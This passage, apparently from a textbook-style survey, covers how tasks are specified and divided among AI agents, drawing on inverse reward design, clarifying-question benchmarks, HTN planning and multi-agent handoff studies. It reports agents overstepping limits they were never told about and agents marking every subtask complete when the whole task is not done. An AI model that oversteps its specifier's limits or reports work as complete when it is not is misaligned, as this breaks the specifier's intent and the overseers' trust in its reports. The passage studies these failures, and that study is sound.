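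Their later paper adds *sub help*, in which the executor does less than the specifier delegated.

Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most departures to cause little trouble, because the executor means well and the specifier usually welcomes some initiative. But well-meaning agents can still conflict. A change may interfere with work the executor can't see. If a second agent is printing labels from the old record numbers, merging the records will spoil the labels, and if a third is already correcting street names, the executor's overhelp is wasted. The agents may also disagree about what an action does, as when the executor thinks merging keeps every phone number and the owner knows the software drops one. Finally, the executor may exceed its role. An owner may object to an assistant who cancels the catalogue even if cancelling it was sensible.

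The executor with the email rule fits none of these cases, because it meant to give literal help and misunderstood the request.

Falcone and Castelfranchi mention that a helpful executor can propose a different plan or carry it out directly. This choice seems at least as important as the level of help. If the executor tells the owner about the tax inspector and waits, the owner loses a little time. If it leaves the table unchanged without saying so, the owner sends two catalogues to 60 people without knowing why.

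### Following the words

Literal help lets other agents plan around the executor, because they can expect it to do what its instructions state. A specifier that dislikes the result can look for the fault in its own wording, and the executor doesn't assume authority it wasn't given. This policy suits tasks where many agents depend on one another, or where the specifier knows much more than the executor about the consequences.

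The weakness of following instructions literally is that the words often don't settle what to do. "Remove the duplicate customers" doesn't specify how to recognise a duplicate, so even an obedient executor has to supply a rule. Where the words are clear, they may cover only the situations the specifier had in mind. For example, the box-carrying robot follows its reward perfectly even when it breaks the vase.

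### Inferring the purpose from the stated reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. If r̃ is the stated reward, r\* the intended one and M the original environment, the executor calculates

P(r\* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r\*, M) × P(r\*)

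The last term is what the executor believed beforehand. The term before it is the probability that a designer who wanted r\* would have written r̃. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour, by their true standards, in the environment where they are working.

Suppose the office robot loses 1 point per step. It can reach the front desk in 4 steps through a laboratory or in 12 steps around it. The stated reward has no penalty for entering a laboratory. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to crossing being harmless and 50% to it spoiling an experiment, a loss of 20 points.

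If the designer wrote the reward for a building without a laboratory, they would have left out the penalty whether or not crossing is harmful, so its absence is no evidence either way. The chance of harm stays at 50%, so crossing has an expected loss of 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, and the robot should take the detour.

Now suppose the original building did have a laboratory on the robot's route. A designer who knew that crossing did harm would probably have included a penalty, and might have forgotten it 5% of the time. The chance of harm is then

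(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.048

and crossing has an expected cost of about 5, so the robot should go through. The same reward function leads to different behaviour because of where the designer wrote it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this inference with cautious planning, and report that this helped their simulated agents avoid harmful side effects. But caution also limits what a robot can do. Every new building contains something the designer never saw, and a robot that avoids all such things won't deliver many parcels.

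### Learning the purpose by working together

The executor can treat the stated reward as evidence of what the specifier wants, and can also learn from what the specifier does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, also called an *assistance game*. Both players act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

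If the person carries a parcel around the laboratory, taking 12 steps instead of 4, the robot can infer that crossing the laboratory is probably harmful. A person who knows that the robot is learning might walk up to the laboratory door first and then turn back, which takes longer but makes the reason for the detour clearer. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of teaching when they solved larger versions of the game. The robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person did better as a result. Their method cut computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows the reward.

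An executor that is unsure of its reward has a reason to welcome corrections, because they are evidence about what that reward is. This reason disappears if the executor is certain of its stated reward.

However, both methods mislead the robot when its model of the specifier is wrong. Suppose the designer copied the robot's reward from another project, and would have left out a necessary laboratory penalty 80% of the time. The chance of harm is then about 44%, crossing has an expected loss of 12.9, and the detour is better. A robot that assumes the designer was careful will cross anyway. In the assistance game, the person may walk around the laboratory every day just to visit a colleague, while the robot becomes surer each day that the laboratory is dangerous. Malik and colleagues relax the assumption that the person acts rationally, but the robot still needs some model of how the person's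 actions relate to what they want.

The robot may also fail to consider the right answer. Suppose crossing is harmful only during experiments, but the robot considers only "always harmful" and "never harmful". More observation can then make it confident in a false answer.

### When is an answer worth the interruption?

The remaining policy is to ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *LHAW*, a study of long tasks with missing information, that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The drawbacks they name are interrupting a person, delaying the work, and losing the person's trust by asking too often.

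In the customer table, 55 pairs of records share an email address. In 45 of these pairs, both records are for the same person, and in the other ten, they are for a couple. Suppose the executor knows these proportions but not which pairs are which. A duplicate left in the table costs the shop £1 for an extra catalogue, and a lost customer costs £30.

- Merging all 55 pairs loses ten customers and costs 10 × £30 = £300.
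- Leaving all 55 pairs keeps 45 duplicates and costs 45 × £1 = £45.
- Asking the owner how to tell couples apart costs nothing beyond the interruption, if the answer is correct and the executor can apply it.

Without an answer, the executor should leave the pairs alone, so the answer is worth up to £45. If each interruption costs £4, asking one question about the general rule is worthwhile, but asking about each of the 55 pairs separately would cost £220 and save at most £45.

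If the executor can undo mistakes by keeping a copy of the table and restoring each lost customer for £2, merging everything costs only £20. That makes merging everything the best choice if the executor doesn't ask, and the value of asking falls from £45 to £20.

The calculation works only if the executor already has doubts. The executor with the email rule was certain that a shared address meant one person, so it estimated that merging carried no risk and that asking a question had no value.

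The timing of the answer matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and then supplied it at a chosen point in the work, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. They used 84 incomplete tasks and four models in more than 6,000 runs. Their model of the problem is

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

where VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on it. For example, an agent may spend 30 steps on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

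The next table uses their results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that require software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The net values assume that a success is worth £50 and an interruption costs £4.

| Answer arrives | Success, goal missing | Net value of asking | Success, data source missing | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | – | 0.33 | – |
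| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | +£15.00 | 0.46 | +£2.50 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | +£1.00 | 0.36 | −£2.50 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | −£2.00 | 0.36 | −£2.50 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | −£4.50 | 0.32 | −£4.50 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | −£4.50 | 0.25 | −£8.00 |

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the work" means the first or second action. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway, but on this benchmark most of the benefit was gone by 30%. They also write that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Their software repair results contradict this, because supplying a missing constraint after 90% of the work still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. Some groups of tasks were very small, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the advantage of learning the goal before starting is large enough to take seriously.

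On their own, the agents didn't ask questions at good times. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When an agent did ask, its first question came about halfway through the work on average.

Agents ask fewer questions when they are told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 trials, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The 124 questions to the executive therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the 142 extra questions to the waiting user added about 0.06 each. A specifier with time to answer might still want the extra questions.

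### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 real reports of software faults. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary without most of the technical detail. Six models tried to fix the faults in three settings: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report. In the third setting, the instructions required the models to ask questions.

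Every model fixed more faults when it asked questions than when it had only the summary, up to 74% more. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. Getting the information was only part of the difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6% of the faults and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 fixed 26.8%, even though by one measure they learned almost the same amount from their questions.

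In a second experiment, each agent received either a full report or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the summaries. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked none for 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly for only 3% of the full reports. Given the same prompt, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. So a prompt can make some agents ask more without making them better at recognising when they need to.

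The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one. Some models may also have seen the original faults in training, which would make the summaries look less harmful than they are.

The better agents in this study explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. This is compatible with the advice to ask early, because reading a file doesn't commit the agent to anything. An agent can explore first as long as it asks before it starts to build on a guess.

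Asking questions also helped newer models, but didn't fully make up for the missing information. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two essential details from 100 MCP-Atlas tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete when given the full specification. Its success rate fell to 47% when it couldn't ask questions and to 78% when it could ask a simulated user. They also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful, because agents often guessed wrong with confidence, whereas a complete omission was sometimes easier to notice.

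An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes this response from asking a question and from showing no awareness of the gap. Like a back-translation, a stated assumption lets the specifier correct a wrong reading before the work starts. An assumption stated at the end of a long report is much less useful, because the agent has already done the work.

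Several groups now train models to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to help. Their training rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, measured with a second, fixed model. A separate reward covers whether to ask at all. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) makes the test harder by hiding several obstacles in each task, which the agent discovers only as it works. Its score penalizes both needless and missed questions, and training on that score improved a mid-sized model.

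### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Specifiers often supply missing details later, without being asked. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how well models use these details. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with fifteen models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents.

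In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. But 8 melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

When the models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task, but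 much less reliably.

Laban and colleagues trace the problem partly to early answers. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed a complete solution, and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. The lower score rose to 65.3 when each message repeated everything so far, and to 76.6 when a final message restated the whole task. A final restatement is hard to use outside an experiment, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

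The simulated user took unusually long to explain what it wanted, but in a smaller test with two models, performance also became unreliable when the instruction came in just two pieces.

Later work suggests that training can remove much of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models on the answers they gave when instructions were complete, and describes the problem as largely fixable. Its tests had only about 100 instructions per task. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes other attempts that lessened the problem by clearing old material from the conversation or working out the user's intent in a separate step.

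### Restrictions that nobody stated

A missing goal is fairly easy to notice, because the agent doesn't know what to produce, but a request with a missing restriction may look complete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these cases using 48 tasks. Each task was written in full and in versions where the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context here includes which files and data sources to use, and constraints include which data the agent may open. The study combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its records, for a total of 20,160 runs.

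| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the intended constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

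When the specification left out the constraints, the agents completed as many tasks as before, but every completed run broke the constraints the specifier had intended. A check of only the finished work would have missed this. The agents neither inferred the restrictions nor avoided the forbidden tools for some other reason, though this isn't evidence that they disobeyed, since nobody had told them the rules.

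The agents received no replies to their questions, so some of the unfinished runs with missing goals were sensible pauses. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full task. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% with missing constraints, because the agents seldom asked about constraints. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with one harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

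Unstated limits matter most when an agent can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) presents 69 tasks in running and maintaining software systems, based on publicly documented incidents. The tasks test whether an agent with a vague instruction acts on the right target and stays within scope. The paper scores only whether agents respect those limits, not whether they complete the task.

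Huang and colleagues advise users to state which operations and data the agent may use before they describe anything else. That is sensible for restrictions the specifier can think of. An executor could also ask about permissions before its first irreversible action, even when the request looks complete. Neither step would have saved the vase, because it wasn't in the room when the specifier wrote the task. The robot would have had to recognise, when it saw the vase, that its permission to move boxes didn't cover breaking things.

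## How is a task divided, and when does completing the parts complete the whole?

An executor can carry a parcel across an office with little planning, but it has to divide larger tasks, such as building a website or researching an industry, into *subtasks*. These are parts that an agent can plan, assign and check separately. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the subtasks and combines the results. In a *handoff*, one agent passes all or part of a task to another.

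Each handoff creates a new specifier and a new executor, and the two can misunderstand each other just as the shop's owner and the first executor did. Dividing a task also makes it possible for every executor to finish its subtask while the original task remains incomplete.

### Dividing a task by methods

Automated planning has a formal account of division, called *hierarchical task network* planning, or HTN planning. A programmer gives the planner three kinds of information:

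- *primitive actions*, which the executor can carry out directly, and which have preconditions and effects, as in PDDL;
- *compound tasks*, which the executor can't carry out directly;
- *methods*, each of which replaces a compound task with smaller tasks and may restrict their order.

The planner picks a method for breaking each compound task into smaller tasks, and repeats this until only primitive actions remain. The result is a valid plan if the executor can carry out the actions in order from the initial state.

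Suppose the office robot has the compound task "deliver the parcel" and two methods, both of which start with signing the parcel out of the store room. In desk delivery, the robot then carries the parcel to the front desk and gets the receptionist's signature. In personal delivery, it carries the parcel to the recipient's office and gets the recipient's signature. A goal-based planner is given only the goal `(at parcel front-desk)`, not the methods, and accepts any plan that reaches that goal.

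| What the robot does | Goal-based planner | HTN planner |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the parcel out, carries it to the desk, gets a signature | Accepts | Accepts |
| Carries the parcel straight to the desk | Accepts | Rejects |
| Does nothing, because the parcel is already at the desk | Accepts | Rejects |
| Signs the parcel out, carries it to the recipient, gets a signature | Rejects | Accepts |

Each planner accepts something that the other rejects, so neither specification refines the other. This resembles the disagreement over the customer table, where the executor checked whether it had carried out a procedure and the owner checked the resulting state.

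Which planner is right depends on what the specifier wants. If the office needs to know who took each parcel, a delivery without a signature is incomplete. But if a robot does not count a parcel that is already at the desk, the programmer forgot to include a method for that case. Methods can specify how the work must be done, but they also exclude good solutions that nobody thought of. A specifier that wants both a method and a result can add a final action, such as "confirm delivery", that is possible only when the parcel is at the desk.

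### Finding a plan and checking one

Erol, Hendler and Nau (1996) proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that whether an HTN problem has a plan is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every problem. This is because a task can reappear among its own subtasks, and the planner can mix the actions of one compound task with those of another. The question becomes decidable if every method puts its subtasks in a strict order without mixing, or if no task can reappear inside itself. For a basic PDDL problem with a fixed set of objects, whether a plan exists is always decidable because there are finitely many states to search, although the search may take far too long.

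An executor's report that a task is impossible deserves some caution, because its planner may have stopped searching without proving that no plan exists.

Checking a finished plan is easier, but the two kinds of planner still differ. To check a plan against a goal, a program can simulate the actions one by one and look at the final state. To check it against a set of methods, the program must also work out whether the methods could have produced those actions. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification and Its Implications for Plan Recognition* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every large NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

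Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries in one afternoon, and its log lists ten sign-outs and ten signatures without naming the parcels. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair the signatures with the sign-outs. A good program won't try them all, but some problems still require a very long search. If the robot always finishes one delivery before starting the next, the program can quickly parse the log, much as it would parse a sentence.

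When the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, some short piece of evidence makes that quick to confirm. Here the evidence is how the task was divided, so a specifier that cares about the method should ask the executor to record which method it used and which subtask each action belonged to. The checker then only has to confirm the executor's explanation of the log instead of finding one, though it still needs some other reason to believe that the log is accurate.

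### When one subtask undoes another

Subtasks can interfere with each other even when the task is divided sensibly. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, which the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. At the start, the green block is on the red block, and the red and blue blocks are on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on green.

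An orchestrator might assign "put red on blue" to one executor and "put blue on green" to another. If the red executor goes first, it moves green to the table and puts red on blue. The blue executor then finds red in the way, takes it off, and puts blue on green. Blue is now on green, but red is back on the table.

The reverse order fails too. The blue executor puts blue on green while green is still on red. To reach red, the other executor has to take both blocks off, and it finishes with red on blue and green on the table.

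In either order, both executors do what the orchestrator asked, and each completion claim is true when it is made. An orchestrator that checks each subtask when it finishes will accept both, even though the tower is only half built. The shortest correct plan moves green to the table, then blue onto green, then red onto blue. The first and last moves belong to "put red on blue" and the middle one to "put blue on green", so finishing one subtask before starting the other can't produce this plan.

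With blocks, the red executor can fix the problem by repeating its work at the end, which adds only two moves to the original three. But an agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't fix that by repeating its work.

A similar conflict occurs in software, where a new feature can break an old one. *AutoSwarm* reports results on 20 long programming tasks with two sets of tests, one for the new requirements and one for existing behavior. With the model MiniMax-M3, dividing the work among several agents raised the share of runs that met all the new requirements by 22.5 percentage points over a single agent. The share that preserved all existing behavior fell slightly, because the agents changed protected files more often, but the share that passed both sets of tests rose by 10 points. These figures are rough because there were only two runs per task.

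### When do the parts add up?

Computer scientists use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to prove that a system works when separate agents or programs supply its parts. Each part has a contract with an assumption Aᵢ, which describes what the executor needs, and a guarantee Gᵢ, which describes what it will deliver if the assumption holds. Let E be the facts about the starting situation and W the acceptance criterion for the whole task. If the parts run in order, completing them completes the whole when four conditions hold:

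- *Fulfilment*: every executor keeps its contract, so that Gᵢ holds after its work whenever Aᵢ held before it.
- *Supply*: the starting facts and the guarantees of earlier parts provide what each part assumes, or E ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gᵢ₋₁ → Aᵢ.
- *Preservation*: no part destroys a starting fact or guarantee that a later part or the whole still needs.
- *Sufficiency*: the starting facts and guarantees together satisfy the whole task, or E ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ → W.

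The proof goes through the parts in order. The starting facts give the first executor what it needs, so it delivers G₁. Those facts and G₁ give the second executor what it needs, so it delivers G₂, and so on to the last. By preservation, the earlier results still hold at the end, so W follows by sufficiency.

In the Sussman anomaly, preservation fails. If the blue executor's contract had included "leave red on blue", the executor couldn't have fulfilled it and would have had to report a failure. Reporting the failure wouldn't have built the tower, but the orchestrator would have known about the conflict before accepting the work.

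Work on the customer table can also fail because one executor assumes something that the previous one doesn't guarantee. Suppose the shop wants each customer to receive exactly one catalogue. One executor lists pairs of duplicate records, a second merges each pair, and a third posts a catalogue to every remaining record. The second assumes that each pair describes one person, but the first guarantees only that the two records share an email address. All three fulfil their contracts, yet ten customers receive no catalogue because their records were merged with those of other people. Checking each executor separately wouldn't reveal the problem, so the owner has to compare what each one guarantees with what the next one assumes.

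Completing the parts often doesn't complete the whole when a limit applies to a total. For example, the owner may want each customer to receive no more than one email a week. If three agents are each allowed to send one, a customer can receive three without any agent breaking its own limit. The orchestrator has to divide the allowance among the agents or make one agent responsible for all the emails.

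The order of the parts matters because contracts can also be circular. Suppose a programmer promises to finish a program after receiving a tester's report, and the tester promises a report after receiving the finished program. Both can do nothing without breaking their promises. AutoSwarm guards against one form of this problem by checking, before an agent waits for a reply, that the other agent can answer without first needing the waiting agent's result.

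### Dividing until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called *contract-first decomposition*, under which an orchestrator may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the orchestrator keeps dividing the task until every part can be verified with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

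For example, nobody can verify "build a website for the shop" with a single test. The orchestrator might separate out the payment system, and then, within that, the calculation of tax on a basket of goods. A program can test that calculation on thousands of baskets in a few seconds. The orchestrator can then give the calculation to an agent it has little reason to trust, because a wrong answer will show up in the test.

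The rule is part of a broader procedure for dividing work. The orchestrator considers which parts can run in parallel and which agents have the right skills, and it may compare several divisions by their likely success, price and duration. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the rejected divisions in case circumstances change. Each final specification sets what resources the executor may use and how often it must report progress. The framework also covers payment, attestation and disputes over finished work.

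Contract-first decomposition makes fulfilment easier to establish, because the orchestrator can tell whether each executor kept its contract. But even if every part passes its tests, the combined result may not be what the specifier wanted.

Tomašev and colleagues give "design a compelling logo" as an example of a subjective task that usually needs repeated human feedback. An orchestrator following the rule might divide it into checkable requirements: the logo contains the shop's name, uses two colours, and is legible at the size of a postage stamp. A program can check all of these, but a dull logo can meet them. Dividing the task further adds more checkable requirements, but none of them tests whether the logo is compelling. The rule even favours divisions that omit this quality, because nobody can write a precise test for it.

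One possible reply is that the framework allows an orchestrator to assign parts to people, so a person could choose the best of five logos. That seems sensible, but the orchestrator would then be trusting the person's judgement on the subjective part, without the precise verification that the rule requires.

Mathematics is a much better fit. A mathematician can divide a theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and give each to a different agent. A proof-checking program can verify every lemma and the argument that the lemmas imply the theorem, so it checks sufficiency as well as fulfilment. In most other work, nobody has a formal proof that the parts are enough. The rule would be safer if it treated combining the parts as a subtask with its own acceptance criterion, taken from the original request.

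Checks also cost money. If each costs 60p, an orchestrator that divides a £10 task into 20 parts spends £12 on checking alone. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and suggest that agents carry out short, predictable and unimportant tasks directly.

### What orchestrators tell their executors

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search at the same time. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

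Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each subagent four things:

- an objective;
- an output format;
- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for the task.

The boundaries matter most to whether the subagents' results together complete the task. A subagent given only an objective can't tell which parts of the subject are assigned to others, so the subagents may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. An orchestrator can't detect this by checking each report separately, since each of the three semiconductor reports might have been good on its own.

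Anthropic also gave the lead agent rules about how many subagents and tool calls to use, because early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while a comparison might take two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. When the subagents return, the lead agent decides whether it needs more research, and can create more subagents to fill a gap. It can't redirect subagents while they're working, and they can't coordinate with one another.

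This arrangement suits questions whose parts are nearly independent. Anthropic gives the example of finding all the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The orchestrator can assign different companies to different subagents and join their lists, because no subagent depends on another's result. The system answered this question correctly, while a single agent searching one company after another failed. Across Anthropic's internal research tests, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that the amount of text an agent used explained 80% of the variation in scores on a separate search benchmark, so some of the advantage probably came from using more text rather than from dividing the work well. Anthropic says that most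 programming work has fewer independent parts and suits such systems less well.

AutoSwarm deals with dependent parts by controlling when each may begin. It represents the work as a graph in which an arrow from subtask h to subtask g means that g needs h's result. A reviewer, usually the agent that delegated h, checks the result against the acceptance conditions. Let a(h) be true if the result meets these conditions and the reviewer approves it. If g depends on h₁ to hₖ, it may start only when

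a(h₁) ∧ a(h₂) ∧ … ∧ a(hₖ)

is true. A subtask that ends in failure or cancellation counts as finished, but a(h) stays false and the dependent work doesn't start. If the requirements change, the system withdraws the acceptance and the reviewer looks at the result again. This gate enforces supply, as long as the acceptance conditions describe what the next executor actually needs. It doesn't by itself stop a later subtask from damaging an accepted result, so the delegating agent also has to check the combined work against the original requirements.

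AutoSwarm's designers tested the system on 117 crafting problems from a simulation of the game Minecraft. In each problem, an agent has to make an item from a set of materials or recognise that it can't.

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without written outputs and acceptance conditions | 70.1% |
| AutoSwarm without review of results | 61.5% |
| Several agents working independently | 70.1% |
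| One agent | 60.7% |
| A coordinator and three agents | 48.7% |

Removing the review reduced the number of problems solved by 15, and removing the written conditions reduced it by five. Each arrangement had only one run, so the difference of five could be due to chance. The simple coordinator did worse than a single agent, which suggests that dividing the work can hurt performance if the agents don't manage the results carefully.

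ScopeAct, the phone agent in which a large model writes subtasks for a smaller one, gives a more direct test of whether completing the subtasks completes the task. Before the agent leaves a subtask, a program checks simple requirements, such as whether the smaller model has entered the necessary text. The large model steps in if the smaller one gets stuck or takes 12 actions without finishing, and it normally reviews the whole task at the end.

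Zhang removed this final review, so the agent stopped once it had marked every planned subtask complete. Success fell from 96.3% to 74.4%. Part of this drop has nothing to do with checking, because some tasks required an answer and the review also produced it. Zhang therefore looked separately at 254 attempts that didn't require an answer and in which the agent without review had marked every subtask complete. In 56 of these, the agent without review failed and the full system solved the same task. The reverse happened only once. So in at least 22% of these attempts, the agent had marked every subtask complete without completing the task.

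The large model wrote those subtasks itself, with a completion condition for each. Failures occurred because its conditions were too weak, the smaller model misjudged them, or a later subtask undid an earlier one. Zhang's figures don't separate these causes, but a review of the whole task can catch all of them. The review works well partly because the original instruction is still available and the phone shows most of what matters. It would help less if the task's result were hard to inspect.

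### What goes wrong in handoffs

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests handoffs in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own role's tools and some shared ones, such as email, and has to ask colleagues for anything else. The 300 tasks include workflows, in which agents change the company's records, and approvals, in which they decide whether a request follows company policy.

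The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62.0% of the tasks. On single-stage tasks, its individual agents did their own share correctly 87.9% of the time, but the company as a whole completed only 61.3% of the workflows and 78.8% of the approvals.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to handoffs, and describe three recurring failures, though they don't count how often each occurs:

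- An agent never makes the handoff, and either does the work itself or leaves it undone.
- An agent makes the handoff but leaves out necessary content. For example, it asks a colleague to publish an article without sending the text.
- An agent makes the handoff in the wrong order. In one case, an agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch, a separate copy of the program's code, that didn't exist yet. It created the branch afterwards but didn't repeat the request.

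Missing content and wrong order both leave the next executor without something its subtask assumes. Extra work can also cause a failure, by removing a condition the next subtask needs. In one case, a developer agent created a checklist file and then asked the tester to create the same file, which failed because the file already existed.

An early error can also misdirect all the later work. In one task, an agent had to update an existing incident report and then involve several colleagues. The agent searched for the report with the wrong kind of identifier, concluded that it didn't exist, and created a new one. The colleagues then correctly updated a personnel case, sent emails, arranged a meeting and linked an article, but for the wrong report. If we looked only at their subtasks, most of the work would seem complete.

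Some missed handoffs are less clearly failures. Yu and colleagues use a majority vote of three language models to compare each agent's actions with a reference sequence, and the vote agreed with human judges in 97 of 100 cases. The comparison allows equivalent actions and reasonable changes of order, but treats a required handoff as part of the task. Eight of the agents can send email, so an agent that sends a message itself instead of asking the collaboration specialist may produce the right result and still fail. As in HTN planning, success depends partly on the method used. This is fair if the company cares who sends the message, but it means the scores don't measure only lost results.

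An agent's position in the chain also affects how well it performs. The specialist who maintains the company's help articles performed its part correctly in 64.4% of workflow attempts that began with it. When another agent began the work, the overall rate was 45.7%, with a range of 34.4% to 54.5%. The tasks differed, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. But Yu and colleagues traced many of the later failures to earlier agents, which had omitted the handoff, sent incomplete instructions or identified the wrong record.

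In three-stage tasks, they also recorded how often all the work so far was correct after each stage. Dividing a stage's figure by the previous stage's gives the success rate at that stage among tasks that had been correct until then.

| Stage | Workflows correct so far | Success at this stage | Approvals correct so far | Success at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
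| 2 | 61.4% | 79.4% | 30.1% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 39.9% | 22.3% | 74.1% |

The last stage of a workflow was especially difficult because it often required an agent to send an email, arrange a meeting using details from earlier stages, and pass the remaining work to the right colleague. One model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, often tried to do the remaining work itself without the necessary tools.

Counting completed subtasks can therefore give a misleading ranking. The same model completed 68 of 120 subtasks in these workflows, compared with 63 for its smaller relative, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But it completed only 6 of the 40 whole tasks, while the smaller model completed 9. A difference of three tasks is too small to establish which model is better at completing whole tasks, but an orchestrator choosing by subtask count would have picked the model that completed fewer of them.

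### Ten handoffs

Suppose that a handoff preserves everything the next agent needs 97% of the time. If ten handoffs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one task in four loses something on the way. A rate that looks excellent for one handoff is much less impressive for a chain.

The calculation changes if "97%" means that 97% of the details survive each handoff. About 74 of 100 details then reach the last agent. If the task has five essential details, and the chain loses each one independently, the chance that all five arrive is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A message can therefore keep most of its content and still be unlikely to produce the right result. The last agent may not notice that a detail is missing, particularly if it was a restriction.

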